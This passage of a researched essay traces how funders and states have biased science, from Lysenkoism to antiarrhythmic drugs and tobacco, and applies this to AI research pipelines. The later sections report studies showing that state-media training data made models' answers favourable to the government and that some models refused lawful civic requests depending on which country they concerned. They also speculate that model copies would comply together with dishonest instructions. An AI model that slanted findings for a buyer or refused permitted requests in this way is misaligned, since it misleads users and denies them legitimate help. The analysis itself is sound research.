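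The agricultural academy met for this purpose from 31 July to 7 August, with about 700 people present. Lysenko's side prepared the meeting in a hurry, and most of his opponents outside the academy didn't hear of it. The geneticist Iosif Rapoport found out by chance and had trouble getting into the building. On the second day the participants toured Lysenko's experimental farm to see a branching wheat grown from seed that Stalin had given him. Lysenko had promised Stalin that it would yield 15,000 kilograms a hectare, when ordinary wheat yielded 700 or 800. The participants saw a demonstration plot, which is weaker evidence of yield than a trial.

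Eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. At the end, Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had examined and approved his report. Three of the eight recanted at once and four later. Rapoport refused, and the party expelled him.

Figures for the purge that followed vary with what is counted. Kojevnikov reports that the party's Secretariat replaced a dozen directors and that the education ministry removed over a hundred professors. Borinskaya and colleagues quote the geneticist Vladimir Strunnikov, who headed a commission on the subject and put the toll at 127 teachers dismissed in the autumn of 1948, including 66 professors, and several thousand people dismissed, demoted or removed from leading positions in all. The larger figure is a count of lost posts, not arrests. The authorities also destroyed textbooks and stocks of mutant organisms, so even researchers willing to take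 the risk would have lacked the material to repeat the old experiments.

Biologists' public statements also stopped being a reliable guide to their work. Pavel Luk'ianenko had used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease. He told the session that he had worked by Lysenko's principles, so the wheat's success now counted as evidence for the wrong theory.

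### The slow reversal

Farm officials gave up on Lysenko first. Flores writes that in the 1940s local officials were already dropping his methods and going back to ones that worked, while the public praise continued. They could see from the harvests which methods worked but couldn't safely report it. In 1952 Stalin let a botanical journal publish an article against Lysenko. Stalin died the next year, and Lysenko won over Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, with new promises of higher yields.

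In 1955 more than 300 scientists, including the physicist Lev Landau and leaders of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter asking the party to end Lysenko's dominance. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy, and over the next two years geneticists set up laboratories inside physics institutes, out of his reach. Yet he remained Khrushchev's adviser, and criticising him was still unsafe. Genetics returned fully to teaching only after the Central Committee removed Khrushchev in October 1964. Lysenko lost his post as director of the Institute of Genetics in 1965, twelve years after biologists elsewhere had learned the structure of DNA. The official who had chaired the 1948 session ran the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978.

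### What the historians dispute

Historians agree on most of these events but not on why they happened. In the most familiar account, Stalin imposed an ideology on science from above. Roll-Hansen calls David Joravsky's *The Lysenko Affair* (1970) the classic example of this Cold War view. That is a little unfair, because Joravsky put less weight on Marxist theory than on officials' desperate need for better harvests.

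Ideology alone explains little. In *A lesson from Lysenkoism?* (2010), Roll-Hansen points out that Stalin systematically cut references to "bourgeois science" from Lysenko's speech. Stalin seems to have thought that Lysenko's claims were simply true and that foreign scientists would come to accept them. Biology was one of five great ideological successes the party claimed in scholarship between 1947 and 1951, and the party did not always side with the more radical theory. In linguistics, the closest equivalent to Lysenko's school was led by the ideas of Nikolai Marr, who had rejected the accepted theory of language families. By early 1950 Marr's followers had nearly silenced everyone else. Then Stalin met one of their few open opponents, a Georgian named Arnold Chikobava, commissioned an article from him, and brought back the traditional approach. Soviet linguistics ended up with the better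 theory, but it was no better at finding the truth, because its conclusions still depended on what Stalin thought.

deJong-Lambert and Krementsov put more weight on patronage and the farm crisis. The government was pouring money into agricultural science, had too few trained people to staff it and distrusted the old specialists. Officials in the Ukrainian agriculture ministry, who had their own reasons for favouring Lysenko, promoted him before the newspapers did. Kojevnikov adds the part that scientists played. Rival groups sent the party denunciations of one another and translated their quarrels into its language. Geneticists did it too, and in 1939 they defended their field as good Marxism and good Darwinism. He argues that the outcomes of these contests were often open, and Siegelbaum, in *Lysenkoism in Biology*, agrees that the experts couldn't know in advance which side would win. In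 biology the result may have been less open than it looked. Borinskaya and colleagues quote a letter of October 1947 in which Stalin told Lysenko that "the future belongs to Michurin", meaning the fruit breeder whose name Lysenko had borrowed for his theory.

Roll-Hansen argues in *Epilogue to Lysenko debate* (2010) that the subtler source of the trouble was the science policy of the 1920s and 1930s, and that there isn't much to learn from direct suppression because it is so obviously destructive. Under the policy's "practice criterion of truth", a theory was true if politicians judged that it brought economic and social success in the short run. After two decades of this, many scientists had lost the habit of judging for themselves. In *Why dogma into science won't go*, a review of Roll-Hansen's book, Turney doubts that the lesson applies widely, because planning science seems to turn into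 policing thought only under rather special conditions.

These explanations are more compatible than they are sometimes presented. The farm crisis made officials want a miracle, and patronage helps explain why they picked Lysenko. Neither would have kept him in place for thirty years if his critics had been free to continue testing his claims.

### Lysenko and the famines

*Remembering Lysenko; when ideology and science meet* (2025) claims that Lysenko's theories "cost millions of lives". The dates don't support this for the Soviet Union. Around six million people died in the famine of 1932–33, which followed collectivisation, the seizure of grain, drought and crop failure. At the time, Lysenko headed a laboratory in Odessa. Farms had started vernalizing seed in 1931 and some must have lost grain by doing so, but the famine was more a cause of Lysenko's rise than a result of his theories.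 After it, the agriculture minister told Vavilov to give Lysenko every assistance.

The famine after the Second World War killed about two million more. Lysenko had been running the agricultural academy for eight years, so he deserves some blame for the state of Soviet farming, though war damage, drought and the state's grain collections were much larger causes of the famine. The case against him is probably strongest in China, where Mao's government had farmers sow seed far too densely during the Great Leap Forward, partly on Lysenko's authority. Even there, grain seizures and the upheaval of the communes account for most of the deaths. Soviet agriculture certainly lost good varieties and a generation of breeders because of Lysenko, but nobody can calculate how many people died as a result.

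### Why physics fared better

The Soviet state persecuted many physicists but did not suppress their theories. During the terror of 1937–38, the police shot Lev Shubnikov and Matvei Bronstein, two of the country's best physicists, and Landau spent a year in prison. Ideologists also complained that relativity and quantum mechanics were not materialist enough. A national physics conference planned for March 1949 could have done to physics what the August 1948 session had done to genetics. Physicists at Moscow University were eager to use it against their more privileged colleagues in the Academy of Sciences, but the party's Secretariat postponed it indefinitely.

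The atomic bomb is the popular explanation for why Soviet physics was spared. Borinskaya and colleagues write that only the military importance of nuclear energy prevented a session against quantum physics and relativity. Kojevnikov, who worked from the archives, instead credits a quiet bureaucratic intrigue. The party's propaganda chief, Dmitrii Shepilov, and possibly Sergei Vavilov, the physicist who led the Academy of Sciences and was Nikolai Vavilov's brother, got the Secretariat to agree that the session was badly prepared. Kojevnikov has the better evidence on who stopped the session, but it doesn't show why the Secretariat was willing to listen or why nobody revived the plan. The bomb may still help explain both. Roll-Hansen mentions nuclear technology too, but also stresses that physics had a well-established theoretical tradition, whereas genetics was young and still controversial.

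Stalin needed true answers about wheat as well as physics, but that didn't keep Soviet agronomy honest. The difference may be in how failures come to light. If a bomb doesn't explode, everyone can see immediately that it has failed. A poor harvest arrives months later, and officials can blame it on drought, lazy peasants or saboteurs. So a principal's interest in the truth protects research only where a wrong answer soon becomes obvious and is hard to blame on someone else.

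From 1949 the Hungarian authorities purged genetics from books, posts and university teaching. Yet the Genetic Institute of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, under the geneticist Barna Győrffy, kept its provocative name, continued its plant breeding research and apparently resisted Lysenko's doctrine until he fell. Szabó (2014), in *The presence and perception of Lysenkoism and Michurinist biology*, calls this inexplicable on its face. When Lysenko spoke in Budapest in 1960, according to a Hungarian scientist of the time, the audience listened in "awkward embarrassment". The resistance was probably partial, since Szabó also quotes a remark from 1965–66 that the switch from "Lysenkoist genetics" would be "considerably difficult". Distance from Moscow must have helped, and perhaps timing did too, because Hungarian criticism of Lysenko began as early as 1953, after only a few years of the official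 doctrine.

In Nazi Germany the attack on physics came from physicists. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates, promoted a "German physics" and denounced relativity as Jewish. In 1937 the SS newspaper called Werner Heisenberg a "white Jew". Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, cleared him in 1938, but the following year the movement's candidate took the Munich chair that Heisenberg had expected. At a meeting in Munich in November 1940, however, supporters of German physics accepted quantum mechanics and the tested results of special relativity. The movement had rivals inside the regime, and Hitler never gave it a ruling like the one Stalin gave Lysenko. Industry and the armed forces also wanted competent physicists. Physics in Germany still lost many of its people. The government had dismissed all Jewish university staff in April 1933, and by Harper's figures, which cover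 German science as a whole, around 2,600 people fled in the first year.

German genetics went wrong with little need for force. Several of its leaders were Nazi party members, and according to Harper the country's leading geneticists had largely prepared the ground for the sterilisation law of July 1933. The Third Reich murdered two biologists and dismissed 39, fewer than Vavilov's plant institute alone lost. The comparison shows how savage the Soviet purge was, but not that German genetics was the healthier science, since a state has no reason to persecute researchers who already agree with it.

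### From frightened scientists to obedient models

We can only infer how much of this applies to an automated research pipeline, since historians have not yet had such a case to study. But most of the steps before the arrests did not require terror. For example, a labour ministry could roll out its training scheme nationally while the trial was still running. It could feed its pipeline questionnaires from job centres that lose funding if the scheme fails, and let copies of the model that wrote the report review it. If it then chose between models by how useful officials found their reports, it would be applying the practice criterion of truth again.

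Terror also works slowly and incompletely. After more than a decade of threats and arrests, eight people still defended genetics in August 1948. Luk'ianenko went on breeding wheat properly while saying the approved words, and Győrffy's institute kept going. An AI model has no career or family to fear for, so a principal can't frighten it, but doesn't need to, because one instruction reaches every copy at once. The copies may refuse a dishonest instruction if their developer has trained them to, but they will tend to act alike, so if the developer removes that training, they will tend to comply together. A hundred favourable reports from one model under one instruction are like the hundred farm questionnaires. The special conditions that Turney thought necessary may therefore matter less once research is automated.

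Recovery could be easier or harder for an AI model than it was for Soviet biology. The geneticists whom the state had silenced still knew genetics, and in 1955 one of them was lecturing on it again in Leningrad. A model that is only following a ministry's instruction can recover even faster, as soon as someone deletes the instruction. But a model trained on years of politically steered reports has no suppressed knowledge to recover.

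The clearest advantage of machines is that their work can leave a record. In August 1948 Sergei Vavilov publicly promised to develop Lysenko's biology in every institute of his academy, but wrote in his diary, "Everything is so sad and shameful." Outsiders could not read the diary at the time, and a detailed study of Stalin's edits to Lysenko's speech appeared only in 1993. An automated research pipeline can keep an execution log, the full record of what an AI system read, ran, obtained and discarded. If a ministry had to keep this log and hand it over, an auditor could read the ministry's instructions on the day they were given. The auditor could also do what historians of Lysenko cannot, which is to rerun the same wheat trial, tell the system that the minister hopes the wheat will fail, and check whether the result changes.

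## How funders can bias a field of honest researchers

A company can bias a field by funding researchers who already agree with it. It can leave its critics alone, whereas Lysenko's patrons got rid of the scientists who could have proved him wrong. Drug companies did this in cardiology in the 1980s with drugs that turned out to be deadly, though the researchers they paid seem to have been honest.

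### Counting heartbeats instead of deaths

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats afterwards, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. It seemed to follow that suppressing the extra beats with a drug would save lives. Bernard Lown, the Harvard cardiologist who proposed this idea in 1979, warned that the drugs sometimes made the heart's rhythm worse and that most patients needed no treatment. His group judged drugs by whether patients lived. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more hopeful and judged drugs by counting extra beats. Counting deaths takes years and costs far more than counting beats, which takes days or weeks. The extra beats served as a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for the outcome patients care about.

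Holman and Bruner (2017) report in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that the companies funded the researchers in this disagreement who counted beats. They also convened a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate such drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker there argued that measuring deaths was "unreasonably expensive". Winkle later found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, so the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth's views did not change after he began working with industry. But he and others like him could now publish a great deal, and they went on to write textbooks and sit on FDA panels. By the mid-1980s, researchers with no industry money were counting beats too.

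The publicly funded Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, finally counted deaths. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), nobody knew whether treating extra heartbeats lowered the risk of sudden death. The trial took patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress and randomly gave them either a drug or a placebo. Judged by extra beats alone, the drugs therefore worked in everyone who received them. In April 1989 the investigators stopped testing two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. By then 56 of 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (Leefmann, *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, 2021). Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or 8.3% against 3.5% in about ten months. Doctors had prescribed the drugs widely, and estimates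 of the total number of deaths they caused run to tens of thousands or more, though these extrapolate from the trial to patients outside it.

Many industry-funded researchers took leading roles in CAST, which is hard to explain if the companies had bought them. Holman and Bruner explain it by industrial selection, a bias that arises in a field when funders support researchers whose honest methods already favour the funders. The funding increases the share of the field's work that uses those methods, even if no researcher changes his mind for money.

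The real case involved more than selection. According to a longer account by Holman, which Leefmann draws on, Morganroth used his position to head off critical discussion at the conference. Companies also published the same study several times and in some cases hindered the publication of contrary evidence. So we can't tell from the history whether selection alone would have been enough. To address that question, Holman and Bruner built a model in which nobody misbehaves.

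### Copying the busiest researcher

In the model, twenty researchers choose between giving a drug and giving nothing. Patients do well 50% of the time without the drug and 45% with it, so giving nothing is the right choice. In each round, every researcher runs 50 to 100 trials of whichever option she thinks is better. She then updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule, using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with.

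Researchers in the model differ in their methods. Let b be the drug's true success rate and b_i the rate that researcher i's method will measure. Holman and Bruner draw b_i from a normal distribution centred on b, and do the same for the option of giving nothing. Someone who counts beats would have a high b_i, and someone who counts deaths a low one. The variance of the distribution represents how much methods differ across the field. Industry funds researcher i if

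b_i > b + T

where T is a threshold. With T at 0.03, one of the values they used, industry funds anyone whose method gives the drug a success rate above 48%. Funding lets a researcher run F extra trials a round and has no effect on her beliefs or her method.

There is also turnover. In each round there is a 2% chance that one researcher leaves and a newcomer arrives, who copies the method of somebody already in the field. The probability of copying researcher k is

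E_k / (sum of E over all remaining researchers)

where E is the number of trials a researcher runs per round. Suppose that nineteen researchers remain and each runs 75 trials. Each then has a 1 in 19 chance of being the one the newcomer copies, or 5.3%. If industry gives one of them 100 extra trials, her chance rises to 175/1,525, or 11.5%. The newcomer who copies her method will qualify for industry money as well.

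This effect compounds. If industry funds five of the twenty in the same way, those five run 875 of the field's 2,000 trials, so they produce 44% of the data and train about the same share of the newcomers. Once industry funds half the field, both shares are 70%.

In Holman and Bruner's simulations, even small amounts of industry funding made the field much less likely to settle on the right answer, and more funding made this worse. When everyone used the same method, the funding had no effect because industry had nobody to select. This complicates the view, held by Longino and others, that a variety of approaches protects science from bias. A field may find its mistakes through critics who use different methods, but that variety also lets a funder choose whom to support. Even without industry money, variety made the right consensus less likely in the simulations, because some methods happened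 to favour the drug.

One might expect a public funder to correct the problem. It depends on how the funder picks people. In one set of simulations a public agency supports anyone who runs more than 75 trials a round. Since researchers start with between 50 and 100, half of them qualify unaided. An industry grant worth 20 trials lifts everyone who started above 55 over the line, so 90% of industry's favourites qualify. The agency thinks it is rewarding merit, but it is paying a second time for methods that industry selected, and the field ends up less reliable. When the agency ignored trials that industry had paid for, the field became much more reliable. (Independent funding as a safeguard raises further problems, such as how the agency would know who had paid for what.)

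Some evidence suggests that grants do accumulate like this. *What, Me Worry?* reviews studies in which moderate collaboration with industry increased academics' output and reputation, and helped them win public grants. But in one study, output fell once companies were involved in more than 30–40% of a researcher's projects, so extra funding can't keep increasing a researcher's influence as easily as it does in the model.

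A more serious objection is that the industry in the model knows from the start what rate each researcher's method will produce, which no real company does. In 2023 other modellers replaced it with an industry that learns by trial and error. It funds some of a hundred scientists, sees what they find and becomes more likely to fund those who gave welcome answers. It still disrupted the consensus, and when methods varied a lot it could move the field to the wrong conclusion. When they added a second funder that chose scientists at random, methods had to vary more before industry could succeed. But scientists in this version do research only if somebody funds them, which gives industry more power than the drug companies had, since those companies couldn't stop Lown's group from counting deaths.

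### The tobacco strategy

A funder can also influence which finished results people see. In a 1980 trial of lorcainide, a drug of the same class as those in CAST, 9 of the 49 patients who took the drug died, compared with one in the placebo group. The investigators attributed the difference to chance. The company dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the results did not appear until 1993, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. The investigators then said that earlier publication "might have provided an early warning of trouble ahead".

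Tobacco companies deliberately influenced which results reached the public. In December 1953, after newspapers reported that cigarette tar gave mice cancer, the heads of six American companies agreed to respond with research of their own. In what the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway call the tobacco strategy, the companies publicised independent research that suited them and paid for more, which they published only if it helped. In 1954 their research committee sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. The committee also supported Wilhelm Hueper, who had shown convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. Hueper was right, which made his work useful to the companies, because it gave people something other than cigarettes to blame. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial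 distraction" and compares it with Coca-Cola's funding of research on obesity and lack of exercise.

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, modelled the strategy to find out whether it could work without any false results. Scientists in their model choose between an old treatment that succeeds half the time and a new one that, unknown to them, is slightly better. They test whichever they prefer and share the results. Policy makers run no tests and start out sceptical of the new treatment. They hear from some scientists and update by Bayes's rule. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and forwards to the policy makers only those in which the new treatment did badly.

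Suppose everyone knows that the new treatment succeeds either 55% or 45% of the time. A result then multiplies the odds that it is the better treatment by

(0.55 / 0.45)^(successes − failures)

Four successes in ten patients multiply the odds by (0.55/0.45)^−2, or about 0.67. Six successes multiply them by about 1.49, which exactly cancels the bad result. Neither study contains a mistake. If the true rate is 55%, a study of ten patients will have four or fewer successes 26% of the time.

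If twenty scientists each test the new treatment on ten patients per round, about five of the twenty results will make it look worse than the old one. A policy maker who hears directly from ten of the scientists will, in an average round, multiply her odds in favor of the new treatment by about 7.4. But the propagandist sends her all five bad results, which multiply those odds by about 0.04. Together, the two sets of results cut her odds by more than two thirds. After several such rounds, she will be nearly certain that the new treatment is worse, while the scientists become nearly certain that it is better. In the simulations, this happened across a wide range of settings.

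Large studies protect policy makers because they seldom go wrong by chance. At a true rate of 55%, a study of a hundred patients favours the wrong treatment 13% of the time, but a study of a thousand does so less than 0.1% of the time. The propagandist also finds few misleading results if the new treatment is much better. Policy makers are better protected if they hear from many scientists directly. Adding scientists to the field doesn't help if policy makers still listen to the same number, since the extra scientists produce more misleading results for the propagandist to collect. Weatherall and colleagues also found that a long scientific debate can be harmful when the propagandist is winning, although earlier work with this kind of model had suggested that scientists benefit from taking longer to agree.

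A propagandist who pays for his own studies should make them as small as he can. One study of the new treatment with a thousand patients would almost certainly give him a result he didn't want. If he counts each patient as a separate study, about 450 of the studies will show the treatment failing, and he can publish only those. Weatherall and colleagues think quoting other people's work is often the better tactic, because it costs less and nobody can dismiss the research as industry-funded.

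Journalists can unintentionally have a similar but milder effect. When a journalist in the model reported one result for each side every round, policy makers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than if she had reported two results at random. American broadcasters were under a similar rule, the Fairness Doctrine, from 1949 to 1987, and tobacco companies used it to demand airtime for research they liked.

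### How far to trust the models

Weatherall and colleagues call their policy makers rational, but only in a narrow sense. The policy makers treat the propagandist's results as if they were a fair sample, and they count a bad result twice if they hear it from both the scientist and the propagandist. Without the double counting, the simulations gave the same general pattern, though the propagandist had less influence. In the example with twenty scientists, a policy maker who double counts has to hear from sixteen of them to keep moving towards the truth, while one who doesn't has to hear from only nine.

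A policy maker who understood what the propagandist was doing could draw much better conclusions. If she knew that there had been twenty studies and that he forwarded every bad one, she would expect about ten bad results if the new treatment were worse and about five if it were better. Receiving five bad results would then suggest that the new treatment was better. So the strategy depends on her not knowing how many studies there were, or not thinking to ask. Weatherall and colleagues accept that people might adjust for filtered evidence, but leave open how well that would work.

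The researchers in Holman and Bruner's model also never ask whether a colleague's "success" means the same as theirs, and none of them can propose a trial like CAST. Real cardiologists argued about endpoints throughout and eventually ran the trial that settled the matter. The model is therefore better evidence that money can push a field in the wrong direction than that the field will stay there.

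Some philosophers think idealised models can show only how something might happen. Weatherall and colleagues claim a bit more for theirs, because historians have documented tobacco companies doing just what the model's propagandist does. They admit that the model can't prove the strategy delayed action on smoking. Doctors and legislators smoked too, and the companies gave money to politicians, so change might have been slow anyway. That seems right. Nobody has estimated T or F for a real industry, and we need studies of actual research, not just simulations, to learn how large the bias should be.

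### The measured funding effect

The funding effect is the tendency of sponsored studies to favour their sponsors, and medicine has the best measurements of it. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review, pooled comparisons of industry-sponsored drug and medical device studies with those that had other sponsors.

| Compared with other studies, industry-sponsored studies had | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
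|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The evidence on harms is too limited to judge either way. Cochrane rates the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

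The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Someone who checked the studies one at a time would have found little to object to. We would expect this if industry selected among sound studies or sound researchers, but other explanations fit as well. For example, companies might pay for trials of better drugs.

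Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided that problem by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs with different sponsors. Wyeth funded fourteen trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in twelve. Effexor did better in one of the three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved in the trial. Most of this difference came from companies leaving unfavorable trials unpublished. Differences in dose, length or patients explained little of it, and the effect was smaller once journals required researchers to register trials in advance.

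Oostrom's finding counts somewhat against industrial selection as the main explanation, at least for psychiatric drugs. If companies had got their results by choosing researchers whose methods favored their drugs, publishing every trial wouldn't have removed most of the effect. The pattern looks much more like the tobacco companies' habit of publishing only the results that helped them. But psychiatric trials use fairly standard outcomes, so companies may have had few methods to select among. The antiarrhythmic dispute was entirely about which outcome to measure, and comparing trials that all counted heartbeats would never have revealed the problem.

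The differences can be larger elsewhere. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* reports that, after adjusting for study design and quality, the odds of a favourable conclusion were 16 times higher for papers with industry ties than for independent ones (95% confidence interval 7.5 to 35.8). An odds ratio can be far larger than a risk ratio, so this figure isn't directly comparable with Cochrane's. It also doesn't show whether the money changed researchers' views or went to researchers whose views were already favourable.

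Funding in technology research is concentrated among a few researchers, as it would be if funders selected whom to support. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) covers 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of all industry support, measured in years, and papers with industry ties had about twice the impact of the others. Ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms behave. Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't claim that the money caused any of this. Companies may seek out researchers who are already prominent, and access to a platform's data may lead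 to more interesting papers.

Industry funding isn't always harmful, and philosophers may exaggerate the harm it does. *What, Me Worry?* points out that philosophers nearly always start from a case that went wrong, such as tobacco or a dangerous drug.

### Choosing among pipelines

Buyers of automated research could select in the same way. This is an inference from the models and from medicine, since nobody seems to have measured how buyers choose among research pipelines.

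Suppose ten companies offer to evaluate the labour ministry's training scheme. One company's pipeline counts people as employed if they worked at all in the past month, and another's requires six months of steady work. Some compare participants with everyone who is out of work, others only with people who applied and didn't get a place. Each choice is defensible. The ministry tries all ten pipelines on the records of an earlier scheme and hires the company whose report it likes best. If the earlier scheme was useless and the ten estimates of its effect on employment scatter around zero with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the most favourable estimate will be a gain of about three points on average.

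A ministry that wants a scheme to succeed can bias research by buying whichever of ten pipelines reports most favourably on it, without telling that pipeline what to find. If an auditor then told the pipeline that a new minister hoped the scheme would fail, its reports might not change, even though that minister would have bought a different pipeline. To detect the bias, the auditor would have to reverse the preference before the ministry chose, and examine the nine pipelines it turned down.

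Selecting pipelines should be easier than selecting people. The industry in Holman and Bruner's model knew everyone's methods, which is unrealistic for human researchers, but a ministry can come close by running each pipeline on old data. Based on FARS, this would cost perhaps a thousand dollars a report. A fixed version of a pipeline will also keep using the method that got it chosen, whereas a researcher can change his mind, as Winkle did. A ministry could move all its research to a new supplier in a week, while the model replaces only one researcher every fifty rounds or so. Other suppliers would notice which defaults sold best. If developers then trained new AI models on published reports, the bestselling pipeline would have written a large share of them, much as the most productive researcher in Holman and Bruner's model trains the most newcomers. A public agency that chose pipelines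 by how many papers they produced would make this worse.

Lack of variety could limit all this. If most pipelines run on the same few models and make the same choices, a buyer has little to select from, although the field then shares whatever mistakes those models make. Suppliers could easily bring the variety back by letting customers adjust the settings. (An agent that tries many analyses inside a single study does its own selecting, which is a separate problem.)

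Cheap research could also help anyone who wants to repeat the tobacco strategy. Automation makes analysis much cheaper, but it can't make patients cheaper to recruit or give a training scheme more participants, so it is likely to add studies faster than it adds data. Many of the new studies will be small, and a lobbyist will have more of them to search for one that happens to support his client.

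## How states shape models and the agencies that use them

A state can influence thousands of studies at once, while a lobbyist has to find or pay for each favorable study. A state can fill the web with text that AI models learn from, write rules for what the models may say, and decide who gets research money. Researchers have measured how the first two affect models, though almost entirely in answers to political questions. The main evidence on research money is what governments have ordered and done.

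### State media in the training data

Language models learn mostly from text on the open web, where state media are free to read but many independent newspapers charge. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies, five of them about China, that traced state media text from the web into models' answers.

They started with two collections of text that they could tie to the Chinese state: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's thought. They searched CulturaX, an open training dataset, for documents that shared long runs of words with either collection. About 3.1 million of its 189 million Chinese documents did, or 1.64%, which is roughly 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders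 or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%, depending on the keyword, while documents about football and the weather stayed near the average. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still take in most of the material.

Companies don't publish the training data for their commercial models, so researchers tested several of the models on a thousand 20-word phrases typical of state media. Given the first ten words of each phrase, the models completed between 3% and 10% of them, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. The state media phrases were therefore probably in the training data.

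To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team further trained copies of Llama 2, an open model with little Chinese in its original training data. One copy was trained on scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and a third on random Chinese web text. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the first copy's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The unscripted news had a weaker effect, so the subject matter alone can't explain the result. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but after 64,000 scripted articles the copy answered that China is a democratic country. This is the only one of the six studies that changed the training data and measured the effect, and nobody outside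 the companies knows how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

If commercial models have learned from the same material, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each prompt had been written in. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China, and about half the time for other questions. A fifth study, which used another AI model as the judge, found the same pattern in answers to questions that real users had asked about Xi or the Communist Party.

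The sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language, with about 134 questions per country. The less free a country's press, the more the models tended to favour its government when asked in its own language instead of English. The pattern held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English in the comparison. This is still a correlation, and it may have more than one cause. Where criticism is dangerous, ordinary people may also write more kindly about their rulers, and a model would learn from their writing too.

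Most of these tests used models from 2023 and 2024, so the team repeated several of them on current ones. Co-author Solomon Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries. Current models also complete far more of the state-media phrases than the older ones did. They all still favour the Chinese government more in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro is overwhelmingly favourable in both languages. Comparing a model's answers across languages therefore understates the slant of one like DeepSeek. Similarly, telling a pipeline about a new minister does not reveal a preference that its developer trained in.

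### China's rules and what models refuse

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 4, providers must uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. They are also expected to make their models' output more accurate, but the article doesn't cover cases where an accurate answer would threaten stability. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A Chinese research institute could therefore run its own research pipeline outside these rules. But if it built the pipeline on a public model, the pipeline might refuse the same requests that the developer had trained the model to refuse.

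Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested whether such guardrails (trained or added restrictions on what a model will say or help with) depend on which country a request concerns. They wrote 72 requests from an imaginary citizen on 18 policy topics, such as the minimum wage and pension reform. All the requests involved peaceful, lawful activities, and each came in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The table gives the share of English-language requests that models refused outright.

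| Models from | Request about China | About a foreign democracy | About an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese developers | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| US developers (four models) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, one of the Chinese models, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese.

The Chinese models also refused 60% of requests for help organising other people, compared with 33% of requests for help with something the user would do alone. They responded cautiously to requests about organising even when it supported the government. Earlier research similarly found that Chinese censors let a good deal of criticism through but removed posts that could lead people to act together.

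The solo requests asked for research and writing, so they are the part of the experiment closest to a pipeline's work. Across all three settings, the Chinese models refused 42% of the solo requests that opposed the government and 24% of those that supported it. At those rates, 100 requests of each kind would produce about 58 critical pieces and 76 supportive ones. Criticism would make up half of the requests but only 43% of the finished pieces, even if every piece was accurate.

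The 2023 measures may not explain all of this. Pan and Xu did attribute such differences to the measures after comparing nine models on 145 political questions, according to *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The experiment that changes only the country shows that the country affects the model's response, but not how the model came to respond that way. Chinese and American models differ in their training data, design and developers' choices, as well as in the laws that apply to them. The Chinese measures also can't easily explain why American models refused more often when a request concerned China. Their refusals may have reflected the danger that a protest organiser in Beijing would face.

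Directly comparing the two groups gives even weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues found that the gap between Chinese and American models' refusal rates was 18 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones. But shuffling the national labels among the eight models produced a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time, and leaving out two of the American models eliminated it. The measures probably have an effect, since developers have to obey them. Comparing versions of one model from before and after August 2023, or versions sold inside and outside China, would be better evidence.

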